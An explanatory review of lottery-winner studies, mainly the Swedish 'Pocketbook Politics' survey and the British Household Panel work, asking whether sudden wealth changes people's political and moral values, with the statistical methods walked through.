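# Lottery wins and sudden wealth as tests of whether human values stay stable

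## What a lottery can show about values

A lottery makes a few people much richer than their neighbours for no reason connected with who they are. Because of this, economists, political scientists and psychologists study winners, mostly to find out how wealth affects health, work and happiness. Their studies cover prize winners in Sweden, Norway, Britain and the United States, as well as people in Addis Ababa who won homes. The same evidence bears on the more general question of whether people still want the same things when they can suddenly do far more.

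Whether values stay stable after a windfall matters to anyone trying to predict how humans would behave with much greater capability, meaning a wider range of things they can bring about through money, power over others or mental ability. People who already have great wealth or power are a poor guide, since many of them spent years pursuing it. The alternative is to ask what ordinary people would do with fewer constraints, but this fails if greater capability itself changes what they want. Lotteries help test whether it does, because researchers know the size of the prize and chance decides who wins it. A prize is only a modest increase in capability, though, and it is uncertain how far the findings extend to much larger increases.

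### Options, beliefs and values

People conflate three kinds of change when they say that money "changes people." A lottery win changes a person's options, meaning what she can afford to do. It may also change her beliefs, such as how much pleasure she thinks a boat gives or how far she thinks hard work explains success. And it may change her values, meaning what she cares about for its own sake. Her values show in how she would rank outcomes if all of them were open to her, and they are stable if that ranking stays the same when she has more options.

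Behavioural scientists have a standard model of choice, which Gintis (2006), in *Towards a Unified Behavioral Science*, called the beliefs, preferences and constraints model. In this model, people pick what they most prefer, given what they know and what they have the means to do. Economists often treat preferences as fixed and explain changes in behaviour through beliefs and constraints. Gintis argued instead that human preferences are socially programmable, because people take in the norms of their society until those norms become part of what they want. The model therefore allows values to change, but evidence is needed to show whether money changes them.

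A lottery win can greatly change what a person does without changing what he values. Suppose a bus driver who goes abroad for two weeks every year wins $300,000 and starts going for six. He may always have preferred six weeks away to two if he could pay the rent either way, but preferred two weeks with the rent paid to six with it unpaid. Before the win he could not afford both six weeks away and the rent, so he took two weeks. He now takes six because he can afford both, and his preferences are the same as before.

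A new belief could also explain the six weeks. Perhaps he used to think long trips were dull, tried one because he had the money, and found that he liked it. His values would have changed only if he reversed his ranking of two outcomes without learning anything new about either. If he sincerely ranked paying his brother's debts above buying a boat when he imagined winning, but put the boat first once he had the cash, that would look like such a reversal, though he may have misjudged himself beforehand.

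Unchanged behaviour also doesn't prove that a winner's values stayed the same. A winner who still gives $200 a year to charity, as she did when she was poor, may now care less about the charity, since giving $200 now means giving up much less of anything else she wants.

Some outcomes are therefore better evidence about values than others. Hours of work depend heavily on what people can afford. Support for a wealth tax depends partly on who would pay it. A person's view of whether a kind of behaviour is morally defensible, which one survey of Swedish winners measured directly, depends much less on how much money they have.

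### Why rich and poor people make a bad comparison

Comparing rich people with poorer people cannot by itself show whether money changes values, because the two groups differ in more than wealth. Surveys repeatedly find that affluent people are less keen on redistribution, for example, but their money may not be the reason. Some people became rich because they already cared a great deal about money, and others got both their property and their opinions from wealthy parents.

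Following the same people over time helps somewhat. Earlier research had found that Britons who own more assets are more likely to back the Conservative Party. *Does the accumulation of assets shape voting preferences?* (2025) used an 11-year British panel and found no link between changes in a person's assets and changes in their support for the party. The voting gap may largely reflect differences between people that existed before they acquired the assets. Still, people's assets change for reasons such as saving, marriage, inheritance or promotion, and a promotion can alter someone's outlook apart from any effect of the pay.

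A random prize doesn't depend on the winner's history. If chance alone decides who gets $10,000 and who gets $500,000, then before the draw the two groups of winners have, on average, the same upbringing, ambitions and values. Researchers call this a natural experiment because chance assigns the treatment outside a laboratory. If the groups differ after the draw by more than sampling luck would produce, the difference is a wealth effect, which is a change in behaviour or attitude caused by having more wealth, other things equal.

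The two methods can give very different results. In *Wealth, Health, and Child Development*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2016) studied death rates in Sweden. Among ordinary Swedes of the same age and sex, an extra million kronor of wealth (about $140,000) went with a roughly 2.8 percentage point lower risk of dying within ten years. Adjusting for income, education and earlier illness reduced this difference only to 2.1 points. Among lottery players, the effect of an extra million was close to zero, and the data ruled out a benefit even one sixth as large as the difference among ordinary Swedes. Most of that difference therefore came from something other than wealth. A difference in values between rich and poor people could likewise come mostly from something other than money.

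### Comparing large prizes with small ones

Lottery wins are not entirely random, because people who buy more tickets win more often. A plain comparison of winners with losers would therefore partly compare keen players with casual ones. To avoid this, the Swedish researchers sorted players into groups within which only chance could have determined how much each person won.

The researchers chose comparison groups differently for each lottery. In Kombi, a monthly subscription lottery, they compared each winner of at least a million kronor with up to 100 players who held the same number of tickets in the same draw. In Triss, a scratch-card game, some winners go on a morning television show and draw their prize from a stack of tickets. The operator fixes the mix of prizes in that stack in advance, so the researchers compared people who drew in the same year under the same prize plan. The third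 source was bank accounts that paid out prizes. Some prizes were multiples of the account balance, and for those the researchers compared people with nearly identical balances.

The researchers could also check whether chance set the prize amounts within the groups. If it did, a player's age, income, education and health before the draw should not predict the size of the prize, and within the groups they did not. These traits did predict it across the whole pool of about 439,000 observations, because the lotteries attracted different sorts of people and paid different sorts of prizes.

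Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues (2024), in *Pocketbook Politics*, a study of winners' politics, wrote the comparison as a single equation:

y = αL + Zγ + Xβ + ε

Here y is one person's outcome, such as a score on a question about taxes, and L is the prize in units of $100,000. The researchers want to estimate α, the change in the outcome for each $100,000 won. X indicates the person's group, and β is the starting level for each group. Z is a set of facts about the person from the year before the draw, such as age and income, and γ is the weight of each fact. ε is everything else that makes people's outcomes differ.

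An invented example shows what the group term does. Suppose four sets of players have these average scores:

| Group | Prize | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Scratch-card players | $0 | 0.20 |
| Scratch-card players | $200,000 | 0.30 |
| Subscription players | $0 | −0.30 |
| Subscription players | $400,000 | −0.10 |

Among scratch-card players, an extra $200,000 goes with a rise of 0.10, and among subscription players, an extra $400,000 goes with a rise of 0.20. In both groups the rise is 0.05 per $100,000, so α is 0.05, while β is 0.20 for scratch-card players and −0.30 for subscription players. An analyst who pooled all four rows would get a slope of about 0.005 and conclude that money hardly matters. The pooled slope is so small because the subscription players started lower, which nearly offsets the rise that goes with their larger wins.

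Including Z, which covers age, income and similar characteristics, makes the estimate of α more precise because it accounts for some of the ordinary variation between people. The estimate would be valid without Z, since chance set the prizes within each group.

The equation assumes that every extra $100,000 has the same effect, which is unlikely to be exactly true. *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2018) calculates how much this matters for a household that can expect to receive $1.37 million over its remaining years, roughly the middle of the sample. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of lifetime income, the effect of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the income the household already has. The last dollar of a $400,000 prize then has about 77 percent of the effect of the first (1.37/1.77). A straight line is a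 fair approximation for a prize of that size, but it would be a bad one for a prize worth many lifetimes of income.

### Following the same people before and after

American researchers have instead compared each winner's earnings in the years before and after a win, which they can do because state lotteries report larger prizes to the tax authorities. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, did this for about 90,000 people of working age who had won at least $30,000.

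A simple before-and-after comparison has an obvious weakness. Someone who wins in 2007 and earns less in 2009 may have cut back because of the prize, or may have lost hours in a recession. So the researchers also tracked people who would win in some later year but had not yet done so. Later winners make a good yardstick because they play the lottery too and live through the same economy. The effect of the win is then

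(change in earnings among winners) − (change in earnings among later winners)

Suppose winners earned $34,000 two years before the prize and $31,500 three years after it, while later winners went from $33,000 to $34,000 over the same calendar years. Winners' earnings fell by $2,500 when they would otherwise have risen by about $1,000, so the effect is −$3,500. The method requires that the two groups' earnings would have moved in parallel if nobody had won, but they can start at different levels. Nobody can observe that directly, but Golosov and colleagues found that the two groups' earnings had followed very similar paths before the win. They also got nearly the same answer when they used people who never won during the period as the comparison group.

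Comparing winners before and after a prize requires yearly records, which tax offices keep for wages and marriages but not for what people care about. Surveys usually ask winners for their opinions only once, years after the money arrived, so there is no earlier answer for comparison. Research on attitudes therefore relies on comparing winners of large and small prizes, using the answers of people who won little to estimate what the big winners would have said without the money.

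In their economic research on lotteries, Golosov and colleagues describe a win as a change in wealth that holds preferences and wages fixed. This is reasonable for studying how much people work, but in a study of values, whether preferences stay fixed is the question being tested. Random assignment makes the preferences of large and small winners equal before the draw, but it cannot guarantee that they stay equal afterwards.

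### Reading the estimates

Answers to opinion questions have no natural unit, so researchers report effects in standard deviation (SD) units, which measure an effect relative to how much people normally differ. If answers on a scale from 0 to 10 have a standard deviation of 2 points, an effect of 0.05 SD is a tenth of a point. It would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd, a shift too small for a winner's friends to notice.

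Every estimate also has some chance error, and its standard error measures how large that error is likely to be. The 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate and shows the range of effect sizes consistent with the data. If the interval includes zero, the estimate is called a null result, because the data are also consistent with no effect.

How much a null result shows depends on the precision of the estimate. Suppose two studies both estimate the effect of $100,000 on some moral attitude at 0.01 SD. One has a standard error of 0.015 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.04, so any real effect of that sum must be tiny. The other has a standard error of 0.20 and an interval from about −0.38 to 0.40, which is compatible with a large moral decline, a large improvement or no change. Precision matters more for value stability than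 for most topics because stable values predict null results, and a study that is too small will usually produce a null result even if values do change.

For a long time, only small studies were available. People who win more than $100,000 are so rare that ordinary household surveys hardly ever include them, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Researchers have to start from lottery records and seek out the big winners, who provide nearly all the information. In the survey of 3,362 respondents that Brännlund and colleagues analysed, excluding the 662 prizes above $100,000 would reduce the variation in prize money by 99 percent.

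A study can also find an effect that isn't real. Researchers usually call an effect statistically significant if its p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce an estimate at least that far from zero, is below 5 percent. Researchers who ask twenty unrelated questions should therefore expect about one significant result even if money changes nothing. To guard against this, Brännlund and colleagues published their main outcomes and methods before they saw the answers, and adjusted their p-values for the number of main outcomes. They also randomly reshuffled the prizes within each group 10,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce an effect as large as the one they found.

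### Turning a prize into a yearly income

Researchers often judge the size of a wealth effect by comparing it with the income gradient, which is the difference in the same outcome between richer and poorer people in ordinary data, whatever its cause. If the wealth effect is about as large as the gradient, money could explain why rich and poor people differ. If it is far smaller, something else must explain most of the difference, as with the Swedish death rates.

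The comparison needs a common unit, since gradients refer to income per year and prizes arrive mostly as lump sums. The usual solution is to ask what steady income the prize would buy. For a prize L spread over n years at interest rate r, with the first payment straight away, the yearly amount is

L × [r / (1 + r)] ÷ [1 − (1 + r)^−n]

With L at $100,000, r at 2 percent and n at 20, this comes to $5,996 a year. An effect of 0.05 SD per $100,000 then becomes about 0.083 SD per $10,000 of yearly income, which can be compared with a gradient in the same unit.

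Lottery prizes look less dramatic when converted to yearly income. Brännlund and colleagues calculate that an extra $6,000 a year moves a Swedish household up by less than one tenth of the income distribution. A prize of about $400,000 is needed to match the gap in yearly pay between a Swedish nurse and a Swedish physician. Someone who wins $100,000 gains only the choices that a slightly better-off neighbour already has.

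The result also depends on the period chosen. Golosov and colleagues spread prizes over the rest of the winner's life, up to the age of 80, at 2.5 percent interest, which gives a 44-year-old who wins $100,000 only about $4,100 a year. Either figure assumes that winners spread the money out, and they seem to. Cesarini and colleagues found that registered net wealth rose by more than 60 percent of the prize in the year of the win, then declined gradually over the next decade.

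### Who plays

Most lottery players are fairly ordinary. The Swedish winners were about ten years older than the average adult, but had similar education, health and marriage rates to other Swedes of the same age and sex. The American winners earned about as much as the average working-age taxpayer, though more of them were male and single. The Kombi lottery is a special case, because its proceeds go to the Swedish Social Democratic Party and its players lean left.

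None of this undermines a comparison between winners, since they all play the lottery, but it does affect whom the findings describe. Players can resemble the population in every respect that official registers record and still differ in temperament. Lockwood, Allcott and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Demand for State-Run Lotteries?*, estimated the attitudes to risk and the behavioural biases behind ticket sales, neither of which appears in those registers. Someone who enjoys gambling may respond to sudden money differently from someone who has never bought a ticket, and a study of players alone cannot detect that difference.

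## Swedish winners' political and moral views

In *Pocketbook Politics*, the broadest study of winners' opinions, Brännlund and colleagues tested whether a windfall changes people's politics, their moral views and how often they vote. Lindqvist, one of its six authors, lists it as conditionally accepted at the *Journal of Political Economy*. Winners of large prizes turned against taxes on wealth, but answered almost everything else much like people who had won little or nothing. They seem to have been protecting their money while their values stayed the same, although the study could have missed a small change across many questions, and there are hints of one in some of the results.

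### The lotteries and the survey

The researchers had records of more than 400,000 players, who had won a total of about $1 billion in four lotteries. They count the Triss scratch card as two lotteries because some winners get a lump sum of $7,000 to $700,000 and others get $1,400 to $7,000 a month for 10 to 50 years. The other two are the Kombi subscription lottery and the bank accounts that paid out prizes. To compare all the prizes, the researchers converted the monthly payments to their lump-sum value at 2 percent interest.

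In the autumn of 2016, Statistics Sweden, the national statistics agency, mailed a questionnaire to about 4,800 Triss and Kombi players. The researchers left out the bank-account winners because most of the large prizes in that group dated from the 1980s and 1990s, and any effect might have worn off. The surveyed players' draws took place between 1994 and 2011, 5 to 22 years before the survey.

The agency got 3,362 responses, a rate of 69 percent, from people who had won $277 million in total. Of these responses, 747 came from Kombi players who had won nothing in the relevant draw, and 1,953 from people with prizes of up to $100,000. Most of the 662 larger prizes were below $600,000, and only eight exceeded $1 million.

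The invitation letter did not mention lotteries, because a reminder of the win might have affected people's answers. It gave the address of a web page that explained how the agency had chosen them, but only six people opened it. Prize size made no clear difference to whether people replied, so selective replies are unlikely to explain the results.

### Views on taxes, equality and luck

The researchers named seven main outcomes in advance and scored each so that a higher number means a view that is further to the right or more convenient for a rich person.

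| Outcome | A higher score means | Effect of $100,000 (SD) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital taxes | more opposed to taxes on wealth, property, inheritance and capital income | 0.044 | 0.016 |
| Capital versus wage tax | wants capital income taxed less, compared with wages | 0.006 | 0.015 |
| Public versus private | wants a smaller public sector and more private provision | 0.009 | 0.017 |
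| Redistribution | less keen on policies that promote equality | −0.001 | 0.016 |
| Left-right placement | places himself or herself further right | 0.022 | 0.015 |
| Belief in hard work | thinks success depends on hard work more than on luck and connections | −0.028 | 0.018 |
| Moral values | has moral views that suit a richer person | 0.005 | 0.015 |

Only the effect on capital taxes is statistically significant (p = 0.003, or 0.023 after adjusting for the seven outcomes tested). The effect is small. *The Causal Effects of Wealth on Political Participation and Political Preferences* (Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, puts it at about half the difference in opinion between older and younger respondents, and about a third of the difference between people in metropolitan regions and everyone else. Supporters of left-wing and right-wing parties differ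 by 0.99 SD, more than twenty times the effect.

The estimated effect of winning on support for redistribution is close to zero, with a fairly narrow 95 percent confidence interval of −0.032 to 0.030. The redistribution index combines views on four proposals: reducing income differences, giving more support to rural areas, introducing a six-hour working day and investing in equality between women and men. Swedes who dislike capital taxes usually dislike these proposals too, but winners' views on taxes changed without a similar change in their views on the proposals.

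The question about hard work concerns a belief about the world, but it is relevant here because rich people have a motive to believe that success comes from effort, which makes wealth feel deserved. Swedish winners moved slightly the other way, towards luck and connections, and the confidence interval of −0.063 to 0.007 rules out all but a very small increase in belief in hard work. People who gained property in Argentina and Ethiopia, by contrast, came to hold beliefs that justified their good fortune.

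Winners' other beliefs hardly changed either. The researchers asked about trust in other people, free will and fate, and whether money is indispensable for happiness. The last question is the closest measure of how much winners care about being rich, and the effect on their answers was 0.011 SD, with a standard error of 0.017.

### Why the wealth tax stands out

Sweden abolished its taxes on inheritance, wealth and property between 2005 and 2008, and politicians still argued about them in 2016. The researchers asked people to rate, on a five-point scale, whether bringing back each tax would be a good proposal. Every $100,000 won lowered support for the wealth tax by 0.057 standard deviations, for the inheritance tax by 0.036 and for the property tax by 0.030. The amount won had no clear effect on support for cutting the existing tax on capital income, such as interest and dividends (0.009,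 standard error 0.017).

If winners were protecting their money, they should care most about the taxes that would cost them most. The researchers estimated that a $100,000 lump sum raises a winner's registered net wealth by about $53,500 in the year of the win, so the old wealth tax of 1.5 percent could add up to $803 a year to the winner's tax bill. Capital income rises by only $1,144, which adds about $343 in tax. Wages fall a little as winners work less, which lowers the tax on wages by about $365. The wealth tax could therefore change a winner's tax bill the most, and opinion also moved most on the wealth tax proposal.

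The match is imperfect because the old wealth tax applied only to wealth above 1.5 million kronor (about $218,000), so many winners of $100,000 would not have owed it. But larger prizes provide most of the survey's information, and their winners would often have crossed the threshold.

Brännlund and colleagues suggest two further reasons why winners might mind a wealth tax more than an income tax. Employers usually withhold income tax before people see the money, while wealth and property taxes came as yearly payments that were harder to overlook. People also tend to resent losing something they own more than failing to gain something new. Both reasons could affect how a tax feels to winners without changing what they think is fair.

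### How the effect fades

Self-interest should weaken as a winner spends the prize. The researchers had only one survey, so they tested this by comparing people who had won in different years. Winning $100,000 raised opposition to capital taxes by 0.068 SD among winners from 2005 to 2011 and by 0.016 SD among winners from 1994 to 2004.

To estimate the effect at the time of winning, the researchers fitted a straight line through the effects for different years and extended it to a win in 2016. This gave 0.108 SD per $100,000, about two and a half times the average effect. They then tried a second method, based on how fast winners spend their money. About 20 percent of a prize still appears in the wealth register after ten years, but the register misses things such as cars and home improvements. Extending the decline in registered wealth suggests that taxable winnings run out after about 20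 years. The researchers therefore assumed that winners use up 5 percent of the original prize each year:

remaining prize = L × (1 − 0.05t), or zero once t passes 20

Here L is the prize and t is the number of years since the win. Someone who won $300,000 twelve years before the survey would have $300,000 × 0.4, or $120,000, left. When the researchers replaced each prize with this remaining amount, opposition to capital taxes rose by 0.113 SD per $100,000, almost exactly the same as with the first method.

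The results from both methods are consistent with people opposing capital taxes in proportion to their current taxable wealth. A person whose opposition rises when she gets the money and falls as she spends it probably hasn't formed a lasting new view of a fair society.

The evidence for fading is weaker than the close match suggests. The downward trend has a p-value of 0.088, so it could be due to chance, and the researchers thought of both calculations after seeing the data. People who won in different years may also differ in other ways. For example, winners from the 1990s held their prize money while the wealth tax was in force, but many later winners never had to pay it.

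### Moral views and the theory of self-serving change

The moral-values index tests a theory of how money could corrupt people. *Economic Influences on Moral Values* (Östling, 2009) proposes that people relax their moral standards to fit what they can afford. The theory starts from cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of doing something one believes is wrong. People can reduce this discomfort by giving up the behaviour or by deciding that it is less wrong than they thought.

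In Östling's model, a consumer chooses her purchases and her moral standards together so as to maximise

u(x) − Σ [ d(m, x) + k(v − m)² ]

The term u(x) is the ordinary enjoyment of everything she consumes, and the sum runs over all the goods. For each good, x is the amount consumed, v is how wrong she originally thought it was, and m is how wrong she now lets herself think it is. The function d is the discomfort, which grows with both m and x. The last term is the cost of self-deception, which rises as she moves away from her original standard, and k sets how steeply. For any amount of the good, the best standard for her is

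m = v − (extra discomfort from a slightly stricter standard) ÷ 2k

or zero if this comes out negative. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the discomfort equals m times x and that k is 1. Then m = v − x/2. A driver who originally rates speeding at 6 for wrongness and speeds twice a week will settle on a rating of 5. If she wins the lottery, buys a faster car and speeds six times a week, the rating drops to 3.

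The model predicts that getting richer makes people stricter about some behaviors, rather than more lenient about everything. Economists call something a normal good if people consume more of it as they get richer, and an inferior good if they consume less. Dodging bus fares is probably an inferior good, since the saving matters less to someone with money. A winner who used to dodge fares and now pays them has less to excuse, so the model predicts she will become stricter about fare dodging.

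Östling tested this with World Values Survey data, in which about 101,000 people in 70 countries said what behaviour they could justify. People with higher incomes were more lenient about prostitution and speeding and stricter about benefit fraud, as the model predicts. The difference between the lowest and highest income groups was modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation for prostitution. Attitudes to smoking in public buildings did not fit the model, and the test still compared rich people with poor ones. Östling wrote that the ideal test would measure people's moral values before and after a change in income caused by something outside their control.

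The Swedish survey, which Östling helped to design, comes close to this, although it has answers only from after the win. The researchers asked respondents how far they could defend seven kinds of behaviour, from 0 for never to 10 for always:

- claiming sickness benefit while healthy
- riding a bus, train or subway without paying
- evading taxes
- buying services on the black market
- paying for sex
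- driving while drunk
- driving above the speed limit

The researchers treated sickness-benefit fraud and fare dodging as inferior goods, so they reversed those two answers before adding up the score. A winner's score therefore rises if she becomes more lenient about speeding or tax evasion, or less lenient about benefit fraud.

The effect of $100,000 on this score was 0.005 SD, with a confidence interval from −0.024 to 0.034, so winners did not noticeably adjust their morals to suit their new position. The researchers also looked at each behaviour separately and found almost no effects. The separate results could reveal a general loosening of standards that the score might hide, because two answers are reversed and a winner who became more lenient about everything would gain points on five questions and lose them on two.

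The prizes may have left moral views unchanged partly because they hardly changed how people behaved. In Östling's model, standards shift only when consumption does, and the equivalent of an extra $6,000 a year may not lead anyone to speed more or hire more unregistered cleaners. The result is good evidence that windfalls of this size do not change these moral views, but weaker evidence that people would keep their standards if money did lead them to behave worse.

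Another doubt is whether the effect depends on when people won. In the 2023 version of the study, the effect on the moral score was 0.037 SD in the self-serving direction among people who won from 2005 onwards, and 0.021 SD in the opposite direction among earlier winners. The difference is significant at the 5% level (p = 0.043), but it was one of 35 such comparisons, and chance alone should make one or two of those significant.

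When Brännlund and colleagues used the remaining prize instead of the original one, the estimated effect on moral views rose to 0.049 SD per $100,000 (standard error 0.033, confidence interval about −0.02 to 0.11). So the survey rules out all but tiny long-run effects of winning $100,000, but the effect could be somewhat larger while winners still have the money.

If there is a temporary effect, it does not appear to build up. Östling described a "moral slippery slope", in which people forget their original standard and make their next excuses from the relaxed one. In the speeding example, someone who speeds twice a week would move from 6 to 5, then to 4, and eventually to 0. The earliest winners would then have the most self-serving views, because they have had the longest time to relax their standards. If anything, the Swedish results suggest that more recent winners have the more self-serving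 views.

The seven questions also cover only a small part of morality. They concern lawbreaking, both minor and more serious. A winner could give the same answers as before winning while caring less about friends or more about status.

### Comparing winners with richer and poorer Swedes

Richer and poorer Swedes differ on most of these outcomes, and the lottery results help show how much of that difference is due to money. The researchers converted prizes into yearly income over 20 years, then compared the effects of the prizes with how outcomes varied by income among respondents who had won less than $20,000. Both columns below give the change, in standard deviations, for an extra $10,000 a year.

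| Outcome | Lottery effect | Income gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Capital taxes | 0.073 | 0.035 |
| Capital versus wage tax | 0.010 | 0.042 |
| Public versus private | 0.016 | 0.038 |
| Redistribution | −0.002 | 0.062 |
| Left-right placement | 0.037 | 0.056 |
| Belief in hard work | −0.047 | 0.042 |
| Moral values | 0.008 | 0.013 |

For capital taxes, the lottery effect is at least as large as the gradient, so having more money could fully explain why richer Swedes dislike these taxes. For redistribution and belief in hard work, the lottery effects are significantly smaller than the gradients. Richer people probably hold those views for some other reason, such as their upbringing or their experience at work. The estimates for left-right placement and the public sector are too imprecise to tell whether money accounts for the gradient.

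Richer and poorer respondents gave similar answers to questions about moral values, including those on drunk driving and benefit fraud. The income gradient is only 0.013 SD and statistically insignificant, so there is little difference to explain.

These conclusions depend somewhat on the comparison used. In the 2023 version, Brännlund and colleagues compared the effect of the remaining prize with differences between people by wealth instead of income. An extra $100,000 of wealth was associated with 0.067 SD less support for redistribution, while the lottery effect was 0.008 with a standard error of 0.039. Given that standard error, the two could be equal, and the same was true of every other outcome. Money may therefore explain more of the difference in views on redistribution than the income comparison suggests.

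Comparing twins provides a separate check, because identical twins share their genes and most of their upbringing. When the researchers compared Swedish twins with each other, the differences in opinion associated with income and wealth became much smaller, but the richer of two identical twins still tended to be more opposed to capital taxes. Family background therefore explains a good part of these differences, but adults' political views can still change with their circumstances.

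### Voting and standing for office

A windfall could also change how much people want political influence. In Sweden, turnout in national elections rises from about 65 percent among people with the lowest incomes to 95 percent among those with the highest, who are also almost six times as likely to stand for office.

Brännlund and colleagues used registers of voters and candidates to study far more people than the survey could reach. Among about 336,000 players, winning $100,000 raised turnout in national elections by an estimated 0.097 percentage points (standard error 0.241) and lowered turnout in European Parliament elections by 0.627 points (standard error 0.425). Neither estimate is distinguishable from zero, and both are precise enough to rule out even effects much smaller than the link between income and turnout would suggest. Winners' children did not vote more as adults either.

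Geys and Sørensen (2025), in *The Causal Effect of Affluence on Voter Turnout*, found that a windfall in the years just before an election did raise winners' turnout, by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points. Timing may explain the difference from the Swedish results. Sweden has digital voting records for only a few elections, so the Swedish researchers had to use the 2010 election for someone who won in 1997. Even so, the effect that Geys and Sørensen found is only a small part of the turnout gap between rich and poor people.

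Winning the lottery did not make people detectably more likely to stand for office, which takes far more commitment than voting but is easier to find time for with more money. Winning $100,000 lowered the estimated chance of becoming a candidate by 0.064 percentage points, from a base of 2.1 percent, with a standard error of 0.096. Because parties choose the candidates in Sweden, this estimate reflects both people's willingness to stand and the parties' willingness to have them, but nothing suggests that parties turned winners away.

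### One changed opinion or a slight shift to the right

The simplest explanation of these findings is that self-interest changed winners' opinions of certain taxes while their values stayed the same. Their opinions changed most where the most money was at stake, and the effect seems to shrink as the money runs out. Hardly anything else changed detectably.

Brännlund and colleagues also consider another explanation, that winning shifts people slightly to the right on many issues, by too little for their survey to detect. Several results are consistent with this. Winners placed themselves a little further right, and each $100,000 raised support for the conventional right-wing parties by about 1.5 percentage points (p = 0.048). The estimated rightward shift in self-placement was larger, at 0.070 SD, when the researchers gave extra weight to people who had answered only by telephone, to compensate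 for those who never replied. That estimate depends heavily on a few large winners and drops to 0.052 SD without the largest one.

The party results don't fit neatly with a general move to the right. According to the 2023 version, most of the gain went to the Centre Party, which fewer than 5 percent of respondents supported. Support for the Moderates, by far the largest of the conventional right-wing parties, rose by only 0.3 points, and support for the Christian Democrats fell.

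To look for a wider pattern, the researchers predicted how each of the other 20 policy opinions would change if winners brought them into line with their new view of the wealth tax. They measured how closely each opinion went with support for the wealth tax among people who had won less than $20,000. They then multiplied that figure by −0.057, the effect of winning $100,000 on support for the wealth tax. For example, if people who are 1 SD more supportive of the wealth tax are 0.3 SD more supportive of a welfare policy, winning $100,000 should lower support for that policy by about 0.017 SD.

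The predicted and actual changes tended to match, with a correlation of 0.64 and a p-value of 0.003. Much of the match comes from the other questions about capital taxes, in which winners have a direct interest. Without those questions, the correlation falls to 0.37 and is no longer significant.

Even the stronger correlation is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests, because the same people answered all the questions. If the big winners in the survey happened to be slightly more right-wing before they won, their answers would all lean that way, and the pattern would appear even if money had no effect. The researchers had no answers from before the draw, so they couldn't check for this directly.

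Support for a six-hour working day went clearly against the pattern. Swedes who favour it tend to be on the left, so a general shift to the right should have made winners less keen on it. Instead, their support rose by 0.023 SD, which isn't distinguishable from zero but differs significantly from the prediction. Winners of large prizes work less, and they may support shorter hours for everyone because they enjoy them themselves. Winners also seemed a little less keen on a smaller public sector, perhaps because they had more time for parks and theatres, though that difference could easily be chance. Both exceptions make more sense if winners were responding to their own circumstances than if they had adopted a right-wing outlook.

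Like *Pocketbook Politics* in Sweden, *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* reports little sign that money changes people's politics, in this case from a cash experiment in the United States. A non-profit gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. The larger payments left political preferences mostly unchanged, and the results ruled out a shift as large as the usual difference between richer and poorer people.

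These results don't rule out a very small general shift. Most of the predicted changes are around 0.01 SD per $100,000, while the standard errors are about 0.016. The researchers would need roughly twenty times as many respondents with similar prizes to have a good chance of detecting them. The moral-values result can't settle the matter either. People who oppose capital taxes score only slightly higher on the moral index (a correlation of 0.16), so a shift that spread from one opinion to another would raise the moral score by about 0.007 SD, very close to the 0.005 that the researchers found.

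A small general shift in political views could happen without a change in values. Someone who has always cared about both fairness and her own finances may turn against the wealth tax once it would cost her money, even though she cares about each as much as before. She may then adjust some related opinions to keep her politics consistent.

The researchers asked whether the wealth tax was a good proposal, not whether it would be good for the respondent. Some winners may have come to believe that the tax harms the economy, and others may have come to care less about poorer people. Caring less would be a change in values, and it should also reduce support for narrowing income differences. Support for that proposal fell by 0.021 SD per $100,000 won, with a standard error of 0.017, so winners may have cared about poorer people as much as before or very slightly less.

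## British and American winners' political views

Swedish winners changed their opinions almost only on issues that affected their own money. A widely reported British study concluded more broadly that money makes people right-wing and that their moral views follow their self-interest. Two American studies, with far larger prizes than the British one, found results closer to the Swedish ones. The British estimate is so large for such small wins that it probably reflects something besides the money.

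### Following British winners from year to year

In *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?*, Powdthavee and Oswald (2014) used the British Household Panel Survey, whose interviewers returned to the same households every year. From the late 1990s, they asked adults how much they had won in total from the national lottery, football pools or other gambling. The interviewers also asked which party people felt closest to, and how strongly. Powdthavee and Oswald converted the answers about party to a scale from 1 (very strong Labour supporter) to 7 (very strong Conservative supporter).

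The main sample contains 8,984 wins by 4,217 people who expressed a preference. The average win was £223, and only 541 were £500 or more. Wins below £500 averaged about £62, so the larger ones averaged roughly £2,700.

The interviewers did not ask who had played without winning, so Powdthavee and Oswald compared people's answers in years when they won different amounts. Their equation was

C = β ln(L) + γ ln(Y) + Xδ + u + v

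Here C is the person's score on the seven-point scale, L is the amount won that year, Y is household income, X covers facts such as age, job and marital status, u is the person's usual political leaning, and v is everything else. Because u is the same every year, it cancels out when the researchers compare the same person across years. They estimated β at 0.021. Other things equal, a man who wins £20 in one year and £2,000 in another should be about 0.1 points further right in the year of the larger win (0.021 × ln 100).

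They also compared wins of £500 or more with all smaller wins and found a shift of 0.124 points to the right (standard error 0.044). Nearly all of the shift came from men, for whom β was 0.032, compared with 0.003 for women.

A simpler count also links winning to Conservative support. Among people who had not supported the Conservatives the year before, 13 percent of non-winners switched to them, compared with nearly 18 percent of people who won more than £500. The second group includes only 354 wins, so its confidence interval runs from about 14 to 22 percent.

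Powdthavee and Oswald also give the percentage who supported the Conservatives before and after a win:

| Amount won | Year before | Year of the win | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.1 | 36.6 | 38.1 |
| £1 to £499 | 38.2 | 39.6 | 41.3 |
| £500 or more | 38.6 | 43.8 | 42.8 |

In the year of the win, Conservative support rose by 5.2 points among the bigger winners and by 0.5 points among people who won nothing. By the following year the rises were 4.2 and 2.0 points, so the gap had shrunk by about half. Each percentage for the bigger winners comes from only about 140 people and has a standard error of about 4 points.

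### From party support to ethics

In a London School of Economics blog post, Oswald and Powdthavee presented their study as a test of whether people's politics come from deep moral convictions or whether people vote out of self-interest and then describe their choice in moral language. They took their results as support for the second view. "Humans are creatures of flexible ethics," Powdthavee said in a University of Warwick press release. In The Conversation's *Lottery wins make people more likely to vote Conservative*, Oswald said the project had made him doubt that morality was an objective choice.

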